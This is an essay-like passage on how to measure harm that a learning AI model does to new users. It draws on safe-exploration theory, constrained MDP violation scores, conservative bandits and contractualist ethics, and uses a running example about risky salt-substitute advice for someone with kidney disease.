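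In their model, an agent sees an input in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. To get the chance of avoiding it altogether, one multiplies the payoffs:

chance of no catastrophe in T rounds = μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

Suppose an agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that chance is always 0.999. Its average payoff is 0.999 over any number of rounds, but its chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. Nash regret starts from a similar product but takes its T-th root, where T is the number of rounds, so the result stays at 0.999 however long the agent goes on. Plaut and colleagues make this comparison with the work of Barman and colleagues, whose bounds imply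 that the average chance of catastrophe per round goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues require the total chance to go to zero, which is a stronger condition.

Suppose an agent improves steadily, with a 0.01/√t chance of catastrophe in round t. Its average risk per round tends to zero, which would satisfy the usual standard for a learning algorithm. But its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 83% over 100 rounds, 14% over 10,000, and practically zero over a million.

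Regret in this model is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues take the worst case over all possible situations, as in minimax regret. They first show that if an agent asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret tends to 1. In the worst case, such an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

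The proof uses very small risks. It divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions to the mentor. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there, and about 450,000 of its guesses will be wrong. If the average risk of a wrong guess is 1 in 40,000, the chance of no catastrophe is roughly 1 in 75,000.

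### When asking a mentor works

The agent can avoid this result if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class with a finite Littlestone dimension, or with a finite VC dimension if the inputs are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers the class can produce. In the proof above, the patterns become more complicated as T grows. The agent also needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, which means that the mentor's advice for one input must be almost as safe for a similar one. If two inputs are a distance d apart, using the advice for one on the other may add at most L × d to the risk, for some constant L.

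The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following and lowers the weights of those that the mentor's answers contradict, which keeps mistakes rare. The agent asks for help whenever the input is more than a permitted distance from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the proposed action, which keeps the remaining mistakes small. The total added risk is at most the number of mistakes times L times the permitted distance. By choosing a shorter distance for a longer run, the agent can bring both the total risk and the share of rounds in which it asks for help towards zero.

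This first model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, which is too lenient if an early mistake changes everything that comes later. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a choice between two unknown actions. One leads to "Heaven", where the reward is high forever, and the other to "Hell", where it is low forever. An agent in Hell that does as well as anyone can there has no regret when judged only on its present options. The researchers therefore run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards.

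They prove that an algorithm which avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also does well by this stricter standard. Over T rounds, its shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe model, where regret is now the sum of the added risks. Since that sum tends to zero, the shortfall per round does too. An agent can learn to get nearly as much reward as its mentor and gradually stop asking for help, even though it starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and some of its mistakes would be permanent.

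However, the share of rounds in which the agent asks falls very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the number of questions over T rounds grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 10 and ignoring constants, that is about 17 questions in 20 rounds and more than 500,000 in a million. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also assumes that the agent observes everything relevant about its situation, recognizes unfamiliar situations without error, knows the class of policies in advance, and always has a mentor to ask.

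An ordinary user's assistant meets few of these conditions. Usually no clinician is available to take over when somebody asks about salt. More basically, the assistant doesn't know the condition of the woman's kidneys. Her message may be identical to thousands from people with healthy kidneys, so the assistant has no reason to ask for help. Because the distance between identical messages is zero, local generalization wrongly implies that the same advice is equally safe for every sender. A mentor who saw only her message would probably recommend the substitute too, so the assistant would have zero regret compared with that mentor even though the woman came to harm.

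The approach is more promising for dangers that are visible in the request. If a kidney specialist teaches the assistant something about one patient who mentions dialysis, the assistant can apply it to later patients who mention dialysis, so the questions don't have to start over with every user.

Multiplying also suits one person better than a population. For a single user making 1,000 requests, the product is the right calculation because there are no more requests after a fatal mistake. If 1,000 different users each face a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, the chance that none of them dies is again 37%, but a developer who looked only at that figure would treat one death and ten deaths as equally bad. Across users, a better measure is the expected number of deaths, which is the sum of their individual risks.

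### One complaint at a time

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism offers a well-known reason to accept a larger total loss to spare one person a grave one. It holds that an act is right only if it follows principles that no individual could reasonably reject. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) explains how this works when interests conflict. People may object only on their own behalf, so nobody can pool the complaints of several people. One should therefore choose the policy whose strongest single complaint is as weak as possible, which is a minimax rule applied to people.

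The safety question about kidney disease causes each of a million users a loss of 0.01 and spares some of them a loss of 30. The small losses total 10,000, so if we go by the total, asking is worthwhile only if it protects more than 333 people. If we compare individual losses instead, the assistant should ask even if it protects only one person, because 30 is far more than 0.01.

Ignoring numbers altogether is hard to accept, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism describes John Taurek's case, in which five swimmers are trapped on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock before the tide does. All six have the same complaint against being left to drown, so it seems that the lifeguard should toss a coin. Some contractualists reply that the sixth swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and that a coin toss would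 treat the other four as if they weren't there.

That reply works only when the complaints are equal. In one of Derek Parfit's cases, Blue and a million other people will all die at 30 unless we help. We can let Blue live to 70, or let everyone live to 35. Blue's complaint about losing 35 years is stronger than anyone else's about losing five, so the single-complaint rule favours Blue over the million. Parfit thinks this is clearly false, which seems right. He suggests that people have stronger claims the worse off they are. That would explain why we often side with one person who faces a great burden, while still allowing claims to be added up. On this view, both the woman's poor health and the size of her loss matter.

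Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* defends one version of a less drastic view, limited aggregation. On this view, smaller claims may be added up against a larger one only if they are close enough to it to be relevant. A smaller claim is irrelevant if the person who has it would have a duty to give up her benefit so that someone else could have the larger one. She would have to put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, so no number of headaches counts against a death, but she wouldn't have to give up her legs, so enough lost legs can outweigh a death.

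One way to measure the harm an assistant causes would be to add up losses that are roughly comparable, but not let any number of trivial losses outweigh a grave one. Many ruined dinners could still be weighed against one very bad dinner. The line between trivial and grave losses is vague, as is most people's sense of what they owe to strangers.

### Prospects or outcomes

So far, we have assumed that everyone knows who will suffer which harm. A developer usually knows only that each user runs some risk. A user's complaint can then be about the risk she runs (her prospects) or about what finally happens to her (the outcome).

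*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) argues for judging by prospects rather than outcomes. Rüger retells Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children will die with Vaccine 2, and each of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg would have. Judging by outcomes therefore favours Vaccine 1.

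But if full health is worth 10 to one child, Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, then Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to her and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. Frick concludes that Vaccine 2 is justifiable to each of them, including those who die, because it was the best choice for them when the choice was made. He would reject a third vaccine that saves 999,000 children and is certain to fail for 1,000 known ones, because those 1,000 had no chance of being saved.

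This argument is attractive, but for new users it makes the view much less distinct from adding up losses. During the cold start, the assistant often can't tell its users apart, so as far as it knows, they all have the same prospects. Each of them does better with the safety question if her risk of losing 30 exceeds 1 in 3,000, or about 333 in a million, which is the same threshold that cumulative regret gave. When everybody's prospects are the same, whatever is best for each person also gives the lowest expected total. In this version, then, individual complaints protect the woman with kidney disease no more than a sum would.

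Rüger's objection to Frick uses a case close to her situation. Doctors test all the children, find exactly 1,000 for whom the third vaccine would fail, and then lose the records. Every child's prospects under that vaccine are then as good as under Vaccine 2, so Frick would have to allow it, though he had rejected it before. Rüger can't see how losing the records could make such a difference, since the vaccine would fail the same children either way.

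Rüger imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot at one weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the 25 strong ones, leaving those hostages at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Each hostage's expected score is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the strong ones, so Frick's view favours letting him kill one person. Rüger thinks that making the boxes opaque shouldn't change whom we save.

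A defender of prospects can reply that the hostages, not knowing who is where, would all choose the slightly better gamble. This reply has some force, but it is weaker for an assistant, because the developer may be able to find out easily who is at risk. Frick allows a risky vaccine when a test to identify the victims would cost more than anyone could reasonably demand. Asking about kidney disease takes a few seconds, though many people who have it wouldn't know. If a user knew she had the disease and the assistant never asked, she has a complaint even if the salt tip was a good bet for her on the information it had.

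John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, concludes that judging by people's prospects fits our intuitions in many cases where we have to choose between helping the greatest number and helping those most at risk, but perhaps not in all of them.

The tail average has the same ambiguity. Suppose the ten users who lose 50 are a random ten out of 1,000. Each user's expected loss is 1.49, so the worst-1% average of expected losses is also 1.49, while the worst-1% average of actual losses is 50. If the ten are people with a known condition, both figures are 50. A developer who reports a tail average therefore has to say whether it uses expected or actual losses.

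Judging by outcomes also raises the question of how to count harms that may have no victim. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, compares firing a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at a person with destroying a box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Zameska argues that one should destroy the box, because we owe justification to actual people and the box may be empty. By this reasoning, a complaint that some user certainly has should generally take priority over an equal one that perhaps nobody has. Among a million users, somebody certainly has bad kidneys, but a small service may have no user with a very rare condition.

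### Does a worst-case rule forbid almost everything?

If a developer counted only the worst outcome, however unlikely, the assistant could hardly say anything, because a recipe might contain an allergen and directions might lead to a fatal crash. The same standard would rule out ordinary acts outside computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which could kill a pedestrian. Lazar mentions planting trees beside a highway because they look nice, although over the years a driver will probably die by hitting one.

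Lazar takes this charge seriously. He sets four tests for any version of limited aggregation that deals with risk, then tries five versions. Such a version should add up risks of comparable harms. It should let trivial harms outweigh a low risk of grave harm to one person, but not a high risk. It should also sometimes permit a long series of low risks, even if somebody is almost sure to suffer in the end.

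| What Lazar's version compares | Result |
|---|---|
| The expected value of satisfied claims | Enough slight risks of a headache outweigh a 99% risk of death |
| Each person's prospects | Sparing one person a 1 in 2 risk of death comes before sparing any number of people a 1 in 10 million risk |
| Outcomes, discounted by probability | Forbids many long series of small risks |
| One person's prospects with the expected outcomes for others | May avert half an expected death when it could avert 99 |
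| The same, but a claim gives way when comparable expected harms outweigh it | Passes all four tests |

The first version of the ban on trading headaches for lives would never apply in practice, because nobody is ever completely certain that someone is dying. If Xavier is 99% likely to be dying, there is a 1% chance that he isn't, and in that case headaches count. With a billion people at risk of a headache, that 1% chance is enough for the headaches to outweigh saving him.

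On the last version, which Lazar prefers, no number of headaches can outweigh Xavier's claim against a 90% risk of death. If his risk is 1 in 10,000, enough headaches can outweigh his claim. Lazar suggests that a person may have to accept such a risk to prevent nine million headaches. The exact numbers depend on judgements about what people owe each other, so two people could apply his principle carefully and still disagree.

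For a new user, this version often means using the total after all. If her risk is low given what the assistant knows, small benefits to others can be weighed against it. They no longer can be once the assistant has reason to think her risk is high. If she mentions in her third message that she is on dialysis, tastier food for any number of other people can't justify recommending the potassium salt to people like her.

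Another reply to the charge of paralysis is that refusing to act has bad outcomes too. An assistant that never mentioned salt substitutes would protect people with damaged kidneys, but in the trials that WHO reviewed, the substitutes appeared to lower the rate of cardiovascular death. Since either choice can lead to deaths, even someone who accepts only limited aggregation can count them. This reply works for blood pressure, where saying nothing can lead to deaths, but it doesn't defend an assistant that risks somebody's life to save others a trip to the shop.

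The encyclopedia also cites Sven Ove Hansson's principle that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic meets this standard for most people. An assistant's early mistakes may meet it for a user who stays for years, but they don't meet it for someone who leaves after a week or whose condition means that the advice keeps failing her.

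Lazar discusses another reply, which judges each act separately and allows a series whenever every act in it is permissible. He thinks this reply is unlikely to succeed, and it seems especially weak here because a developer who sets one rule for a million users makes a single decision and can estimate how many of them it will harm, whereas a driver makes a new decision on every trip. (A fixed limit on the risk of each act is a constraint and raises its own problems.)

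## Can early harm be measured by counting violations of a constraint?

A developer could set a limit on how much harm any answer may do to the user and judge an assistant by how often it exceeds that limit. Trials that look for the right dose of a new drug use a limit of this kind for toxic side effects. Depending on how violations are scored, a limit may avoid the faults of two other measures. A total can let many good answers offset one very bad one, and a measure based on the worst outcome depends entirely on a single case, however unusual.

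### Three scores for a broken limit

In a constrained learning problem, a learner tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a cost within a limit. At the start, it knows neither the rewards nor the costs of its options. Suppose the cost is the user's loss. If ℓ_t is the loss in round t and c is the limit, there are three ways to score the violations:

- number of violations: how many rounds have ℓ_t > c
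- strong violation: the sum of max(0, ℓ_t − c) over all rounds
- weak violation: the sum of (ℓ_t − c) over all rounds

The strong score adds up only the amounts by which rounds exceed the limit. The weak score also subtracts the amounts by which rounds fall below it, so a round below the limit offsets a round above it.

Suppose the limit is 10 and the losses alternate between 18 and 2 for 100 rounds. Half the rounds exceed the limit by 8 points each, so the strong violation is 400. The other half are 8 points below the limit and cancel out the excess in the weak violation, which is therefore zero, the same as for an assistant that loses 10 every round.

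The scores for assistants A, B and C over their 100 requests, with the same limit, are as follows.

| Assistant | Losses above zero | Violations | Strong violation | Weak violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15, 15 | 2 | 10 | −970 |
| B | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 8 | −952 |
| C | 40 | 1 | 30 | −960 |

The weak score ranks the three assistants in the same order as their total losses. This always happens, because the weak score is the total loss minus c times the number of rounds, and that deduction is the same for every assistant. The objection that cumulative regret lets good answers offset bad ones therefore also applies to weak violation.

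The strong scores equal the harm the three assistants do if the default is 10 points below the best result. A limit on losses therefore works much like a default, since a shortfall within the limit is not counted.

### Why the weak score lasted so long

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that driving very carefully in the next round does not make up for crashing the car in this one. Yet because of how the most practical algorithms work, their guarantees for years covered only the weak score, which lets safe rounds offset violations.

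The usual model is a constrained Markov decision process. The learner goes through many episodes, each a series of steps in which one choice affects the next situation, as in a conversation. Before each episode, it picks a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The constraint limits the policy's expected cost over the episode.

A primal-dual algorithm picks policies that do well on reward minus a penalty weight times the amount by which they exceed the limit. It raises the weight after an episode that broke the limit and lowers it after one that stayed within it. When the weight is low, a risky policy looks best and breaks the limit, so the weight rises until a very cautious policy looks best, and then the weight falls again. The policies can go back and forth indefinitely. Their average approaches the best safe policy, which is enough for the weak score, but the individual policies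 don't. Müller and colleagues ran such algorithms in simple simulated environments and found that the strong score kept growing in proportion to the number of episodes.

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) review earlier results in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*. In 2020, Efroni and co-authors gave the first algorithm whose strong violation grows only like √T over T episodes, but it was very slow because it had to solve a large linear program in each episode. They left open whether a primal-dual algorithm could do as well. Müller and colleagues gave the first positive answer in 2024. They added a reward for randomness in the policy and a penalty on the Lagrange multiplier (the weight given to the constraint), which damp the algorithm's oscillations, and proved a bound of T^0.93. Later that year, Stradi and colleagues reduced the bound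 to √T.

T^0.93 grows much faster than √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, T^0.93 is about 72 and √T is 10 over 100 episodes. Over a million episodes, they are about 380,000 and 1,000.

A bound on the strong score also limits the number of serious violations. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that if the strong violation is V, at most V/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. Assistant B has a strong violation of 8, so it can exceed the limit by 2 points or more at most four times, and it does so exactly four times. The strong score does not limit the number of tiny violations, since a thousand excesses of 0.008 also add up to 8.

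*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) proves that the strong violation can stay almost constant however long the learner continues. Its algorithm aims for a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes that limit as it learns. The margin between the two limits shrinks slowly, like t^(−1/6). If it started at 5 points, it would still be 2.5 points at the 64th episode and half a point at the millionth. The stricter limit reduces reward, so regret grows like T^(5/6) instead of √T.

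An "almost constant" total can still include a lot of harm to a new user, because the constant includes the cold start. The proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode of an initial stretch, and the length of that stretch grows at least like the ninth power of the number of steps per episode. In the small simulated problems that Zuo and colleagues used, with five steps per episode, this comes to almost two million episodes before other factors are included. Encouragingly, violations in the simulations stayed close to zero from the start. However, the researchers had cut the safety margin to a hundred-thousandth of what the theory prescribes, so the proof doesn't strictly cover what they tested.

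*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) still uses the weak score, bounding a "soft" violation in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

### What zero violations require

For some uses, even a few violations are too many. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, showed that a learner can avoid violations altogether, with arbitrarily high probability, if it starts with a safe baseline, meaning a policy it knows to be strictly within the limit.

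The algorithm first repeats the baseline until it has a fairly precise estimate of the baseline's cost. From then on, it considers only policies that would respect the limit even if costs were as high as the data allow. Among these, it picks the one that would be best if rewards were as high as the data allow. As data accumulate, more policies meet the cost requirement.

The regret bound grows as the baseline gets closer to the limit. If the limit is c and the baseline uses c_0 of it, the main part of the bound is proportional to √T / (c − c_0). With a limit of 10, a baseline that uses 9 makes this part five times as large as a baseline that uses 5. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) later tightened the bound in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but it still includes the division by c − c_0. They also explain that the learner needs a baseline because it starts with no information,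 which makes the limit hard to respect in the first episodes.

| Algorithm | Needs a known safe policy? | Strong violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and co-authors, 2020 | No | √T | √T |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Zero | √T |
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | √T | √T |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | No | T^0.93 | T^0.93 |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | No | √T | √T |
| Zuo and colleagues, 2026 | No | Almost constant | T^(5/6) |

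More recent work has relaxed some conditions, but not this one. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) achieves zero violations while falling back on the safe policy only a logarithmic number of times. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees zero violations only after an estimation phase. Any policy used during that phase may break the limit, so the guarantee doesn't protect users who arrive then.

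It is unclear what an assistant could use as a safe baseline for a new user. In the diet example, the woman with kidney disease loses 15 points if the assistant says nothing, which breaks the limit of 10. She loses exactly 10 if it gives vague advice, which is within the limit but leaves no room, so Liu and colleagues' bound would divide by zero.

The standard tip is worse still, although it may look safe in the developer's records. Suppose 2% of users lose 30 points by following it and everyone else loses nothing. A developer who tests it on thousands of people finds an average loss of 0.6 points, far below the limit. But each time the tip is given to one of the 2%, the loss exceeds the limit by 20 points. A baseline that is safe for the average user may therefore not be safe for a new user.

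A good candidate baseline for this particular danger is to tell everybody to eat less salt and to ask a doctor before using a substitute. But the developer can know this is safe only because somebody has already thought of kidney disease. Defaults based on a user's age likewise deal with one difference that somebody has thought of. An assistant would most need a baseline for the dangers nobody has thought of.

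One could apply the limit to harm instead of loss, with "no answer" as the default. Saying nothing is then safe by definition, because its harm is zero. This seems a better use of a limit, since few people would call an assistant's failure to help a violation. But an assistant that stays silent learns almost nothing about how its answers would turn out.

The algorithm would have to get that information by taking small gambles, which the usual constraint permits because it limits only expected harm. A policy that says nothing 90% of the time and gives an answer with a harm of 100 the other 10% of the time has an expected harm of 10, so it satisfies a limit of 10. An algorithm can therefore have zero violations and still do somebody the greatest possible harm. A developer who wants to rule this out has to limit the probability of serious harm rather than the expected harm.

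These methods also assume that the learner receives a noisy measurement of the constrained quantity after each choice. An assistant usually doesn't find out, for example, that someone's potassium has risen.

### Saving up for an experiment

A conservative bandit uses a baseline more flexibly. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company called Zonlex, whose manager wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. If μ_0 is the mean reward of the current website and μ_s is the mean reward of the version shown in round s, the constraint is

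μ_1 + μ_2 + … + μ_t ≥ (1 − α) × μ_0 × t for every t

with α = 0.1. The company can think of the difference between the two sides as a budget. Each time it shows the old website, it earns μ_0 but needed only 0.9 μ_0, so the budget grows by 0.1 μ_0. Showing a new version that turns out to be worthless costs 0.9 μ_0. Nine rounds with the old website therefore pay for one round with something completely unknown.

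In each round, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues finds the option an ordinary bandit algorithm would choose. It then calculates the budget using pessimistic assumptions about everything it has tried so far. If the budget would stay positive, it shows that option, and otherwise it shows the old website. A simpler plan is to show only the old website until the budget can cover any later losses. That multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ_0), whereas the algorithm of Wu and colleagues only adds about K/(αμ_0) to it, where K is the number of alternatives.

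Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an extra loss of this order in the worst case. With ten alternatives and a default that is useful half the time, K/(αμ_0) is 200 useful answers, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is a small loss for a busy website, but a new user may make only 20 requests in her first weeks. Over those 20 requests, the constraint allows the assistant to try something wholly unknown on her twice.

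The budget again lets good answers cancel bad ones, which the strong score was meant to prevent. After nine good answers, the assistant is allowed to give a worthless one. The only improvement over the weak score is that the good answers must come first, so the assistant can't start with bad answers and make up for them later. This is reasonable for Zonlex, because money earned on Monday can offset losses on Tuesday, but nine good recipes don't undo a dangerous rise in potassium. And if a service keeps one budget for all its users, good answers to some users allow experiments that harm others.

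A stricter version of the constraint doesn't let extra reward from earlier rounds offset a later loss. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward in each round to be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned in that round. This protects each request separately, but only as well as the baseline does. If the baseline recommends the salt substitute to the woman with kidney disease, then with α = 0.1 the constraint guarantees her only 90% of the reward from a bad recommendation.

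Long experience with a baseline doesn't solve the problem either. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) points out that baseline data may show clearly how the baseline performs but reveal little about other actions.

### Minimizing violations or refusing to commit them

Suppose an assistant could break the limit for five new users now and learn enough from them to avoid fifty violations later. Anyone who wants as few violations as possible should approve. The philosopher Robert Nozick called the moral version of this view a "utilitarianism of rights". It permits violating some people's rights to protect the rights of more people. A side constraint, in Nozick's sense, forbids the violation no matter what it would prevent.

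In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tests whether someone who thinks a type of act is wrong accepts a constraint against it by asking whether one should commit a single such act to prevent several later ones. A person who accepts a constraint says no. Tarsney adds that this applies even if the later acts would be one's own. On this view, one ought not to lie now even if that is the only way to avoid telling five equally bad lies later.

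By this test, all three scores belong with the utilitarianism of rights, because each lets a developer accept violations now in exchange for fewer or smaller ones later. An algorithm with an estimation phase makes that trade. Only a requirement of zero violations throughout, as in the work of Liu and colleagues, resembles a side constraint, and even that requirement is met only with high probability.

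There is a good case for the side constraint when the users are strangers. The five new users could fairly complain that the developer used them as test material, and the fifty later violations don't answer that complaint. But the constraint seems too strict when the same person would suffer all the violations. If she agrees to one bad answer today to be spared ten next month, it is hard to see whose right the assistant has violated.

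It is also difficult to treat an assistant's mistakes as violations of a moral constraint. The usual examples of constraints are bans on lying or on intentionally killing an innocent person. An assistant that recommends the wrong salt because it doesn't know the user does nothing like that. Its developer, though, knowingly exposes people to a risk. A suitable constraint would therefore have to limit risks, and such limits have their own problems.

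### Small risks that add up

A ban on every answer with any risk of grave harm would leave the assistant with almost nothing to say, as a strict worst-case rule would. Giving such harm infinite weight doesn't help either. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith imagines a doctor who must choose among three drugs for a patient who will die without treatment. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20% with the first drug, 1% with the second and 1 in 100 million with the third. If death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have the same infinitely bad expected value, and the doctor has no reason to prefer the third.

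The natural remedy is to set a threshold, so that an answer is permissible if its risk of causing grave harm is below, say, 1%. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) raises a well-known objection to this, which Tarsney restates. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each of them only by shooting him. You may kill a deliberate attacker but not an innocent person, and you aren't sure which they are. Suppose the threshold is 5% and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot is then permissible on its own, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so it seems that you may not shoot both.

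An assistant runs into this problem quickly. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of seriously harming the user, every one of them passes a 1% threshold. Over 100 requests, the chance of at least one such harm is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

The guarantees in the mathematical literature can weaken in the same way. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an algorithm explores safely throughout a run with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of rounds. With δ = 0.1% and 100 rounds, the guaranteed probability is 90%. An engineer can choose a smaller δ and collect more data. The moral question is harder because it isn't clear which set of risks the threshold should apply to.

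Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, whom Tarsney cites among the defenders of thresholds, reply that the conflict disappears if the constraint rests on what each individual may object to. Each skier can object to a 4% risk of being killed while innocent, but nobody can object to a risk of 7.8%, because nobody bears it.

Tarsney's own reply, which he calls "Minimalism", is that constraints apply to one choice at a time. The constraint applies separately to shooting the first skier and to shooting the second. If each choice is permissible, then so is shooting both, whatever the combined risk.

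The two replies give different results for one user and for many. In this table, the threshold is again 1%, and each answer has a 0.1% chance of causing grave harm.

| Case | Highest risk to one person | Expected number of harms | By individual objections | By single choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user, 100 requests | 9.5% | 0.1 | Not permissible | Permissible |
| 100 users, one request each | 0.1% | 0.1 | Permissible | Permissible |
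| A million users, one request each | 0.1% | 1,000 | Permissible | Permissible |

The appeal to individual objections doesn't remove the conflict when the same woman bears all 100 risks. She can object to their sum even though she couldn't object to any one of them. That seems right, and it suggests applying the threshold to each person's total risk. To keep her total below 1% over 100 requests, each answer could carry a risk of only about 0.01%.

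Tarsney doubts that people have such a "moral risk budget", since it would forbid one person to take a risk that another may take, merely because the first has taken more risks before. This doubt is reasonable when the risks fall on different strangers, but a cap on total risk is much more natural when all the risks fall on one user. The cap has to be a plan made in advance, though. If the user has come through 99 requests unharmed, those risks are over, and it would be silly to refuse her a helpful last answer because the budget is used up.

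Judging each choice separately fails in the one-user case because it ignores the user's complaint about the total. It is also difficult to apply to a developer. Tarsney considers an agent who is permitted to take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, and who does this a thousand times for different people. At least one innocent death is then practically certain. In the first version, she has a thousand buttons. In the second, she also has a master button with the same effect as all of them. In the third, she has only the master button. Tarsney thinks a defender of absolute constraints should permit her to act in the first two cases but not the third, because only in the third does she face a single choice.

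By this standard, a developer that can only choose whether to release one set of rules for everybody has just the master button, while a developer that can adjust the rules for each kind of request has many buttons. The second developer could then permissibly cause harms that the first could not, even if their assistants gave the same answers. Tarsney admits that results like this are very counterintuitive, but he thinks the alternatives are worse for anyone who believes in absolute constraints.

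With a million users, both replies permit about 1,000 grave harms, provided each user's risk is low. Someone who judges by people's prospects, as Frick does, can accept this if the risk is worth taking for each user. But the 0.1% may be only an average, with the answer almost certain to harm 1 user in 1,000 and very unlikely to harm the rest. The users at high risk do have an objection if the developer could have identified them.

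Dividing up a risk can also make it seem to disappear. Martin Smith describes a pile of 10 million pills that relieve headaches, except for ten that are poisoned. Suppose we may ignore any outcome less likely than 1 in 5 million. We may not ignore the chance of handing over a poisoned pill, which is 1 in a million. But the chance of handing over any particular poisoned pill is 1 in 10 million, so if we treat the ten poisoned pills as ten outcomes, we may ignore them all. A developer could do the same by listing a hundred rare conditions separately and dismissing each as too rare to matter.

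Smith's solution is to ask how abnormal an outcome would be, as well as how probable. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If a sober driver has a fatal accident on a short trip in a car that works properly, something unusual must have happened. If someone picks a pill at random and gets a poisoned one, the outcome needs no special explanation, even if we divide it into ten narrower outcomes.

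This fits the salt advice well. It would not be strange for a user with high blood pressure to turn out to have undiagnosed kidney disease, so the assistant may not ignore that possibility, however finely someone divides it. But the test may be too strict. Under it, we also could not ignore a single poisoned pill among 10 million. Almost any health advice is dangerous for people with some rare condition, so an assistant that took all such conditions seriously would again say very little.

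### Severity, and the choice of limit

Even if we know which risks to combine, a loss of 11 and a loss of 100 count as one violation each. This gives a developer a perverse incentive to concentrate harm. If two users would each lose 11, changing the assistant so that one loses 100 and the other nothing would halve the number of violations. Assistant C has the best count of the three because it does all its damage at once. A count also gives no reason to make an answer less bad once it is over the limit.

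Neither the count nor the strong score includes losses below the limit. An assistant that makes its user lose 9.9 points on each of 100 requests has no violations, although she loses 990 points in all, compared with 40 for C's user.

The strong score does take severity into account, but its results depend on the limit as much as a count does.

| Limit | Violations by A, B and C | Strong violation of A, B and C |
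|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4, 1 | 30, 48, 40 |
| 10 | 2, 4, 1 | 10, 8, 30 |
| 13 | 2, 0, 1 | 4, 0, 27 |
| 20 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 20 |
| 45 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With a limit of 10, C has the fewest violations and B the most. With a limit of 13, B has the fewest and A the most, and at 20 only C has any. The strong score changes more gradually. It equals the total loss when the limit is zero, and depends increasingly on the worst outcomes alone as the limit rises. Choosing a limit is therefore partly a choice between measuring total loss and measuring the worst outcomes, the two measures the limit was supposed to replace.

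Philosophers have found it hard to say where such a threshold should be. Tarsney asks why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be acceptable and a 28% chance forbidden. He derives one threshold from a principle that is hard to reject: you shouldn't choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather watch a game. If keeping a promise matters more than any game, and breaking one is worse than any boring afternoon, then under this principle you should help her once the chance that you promised is at least 50%.

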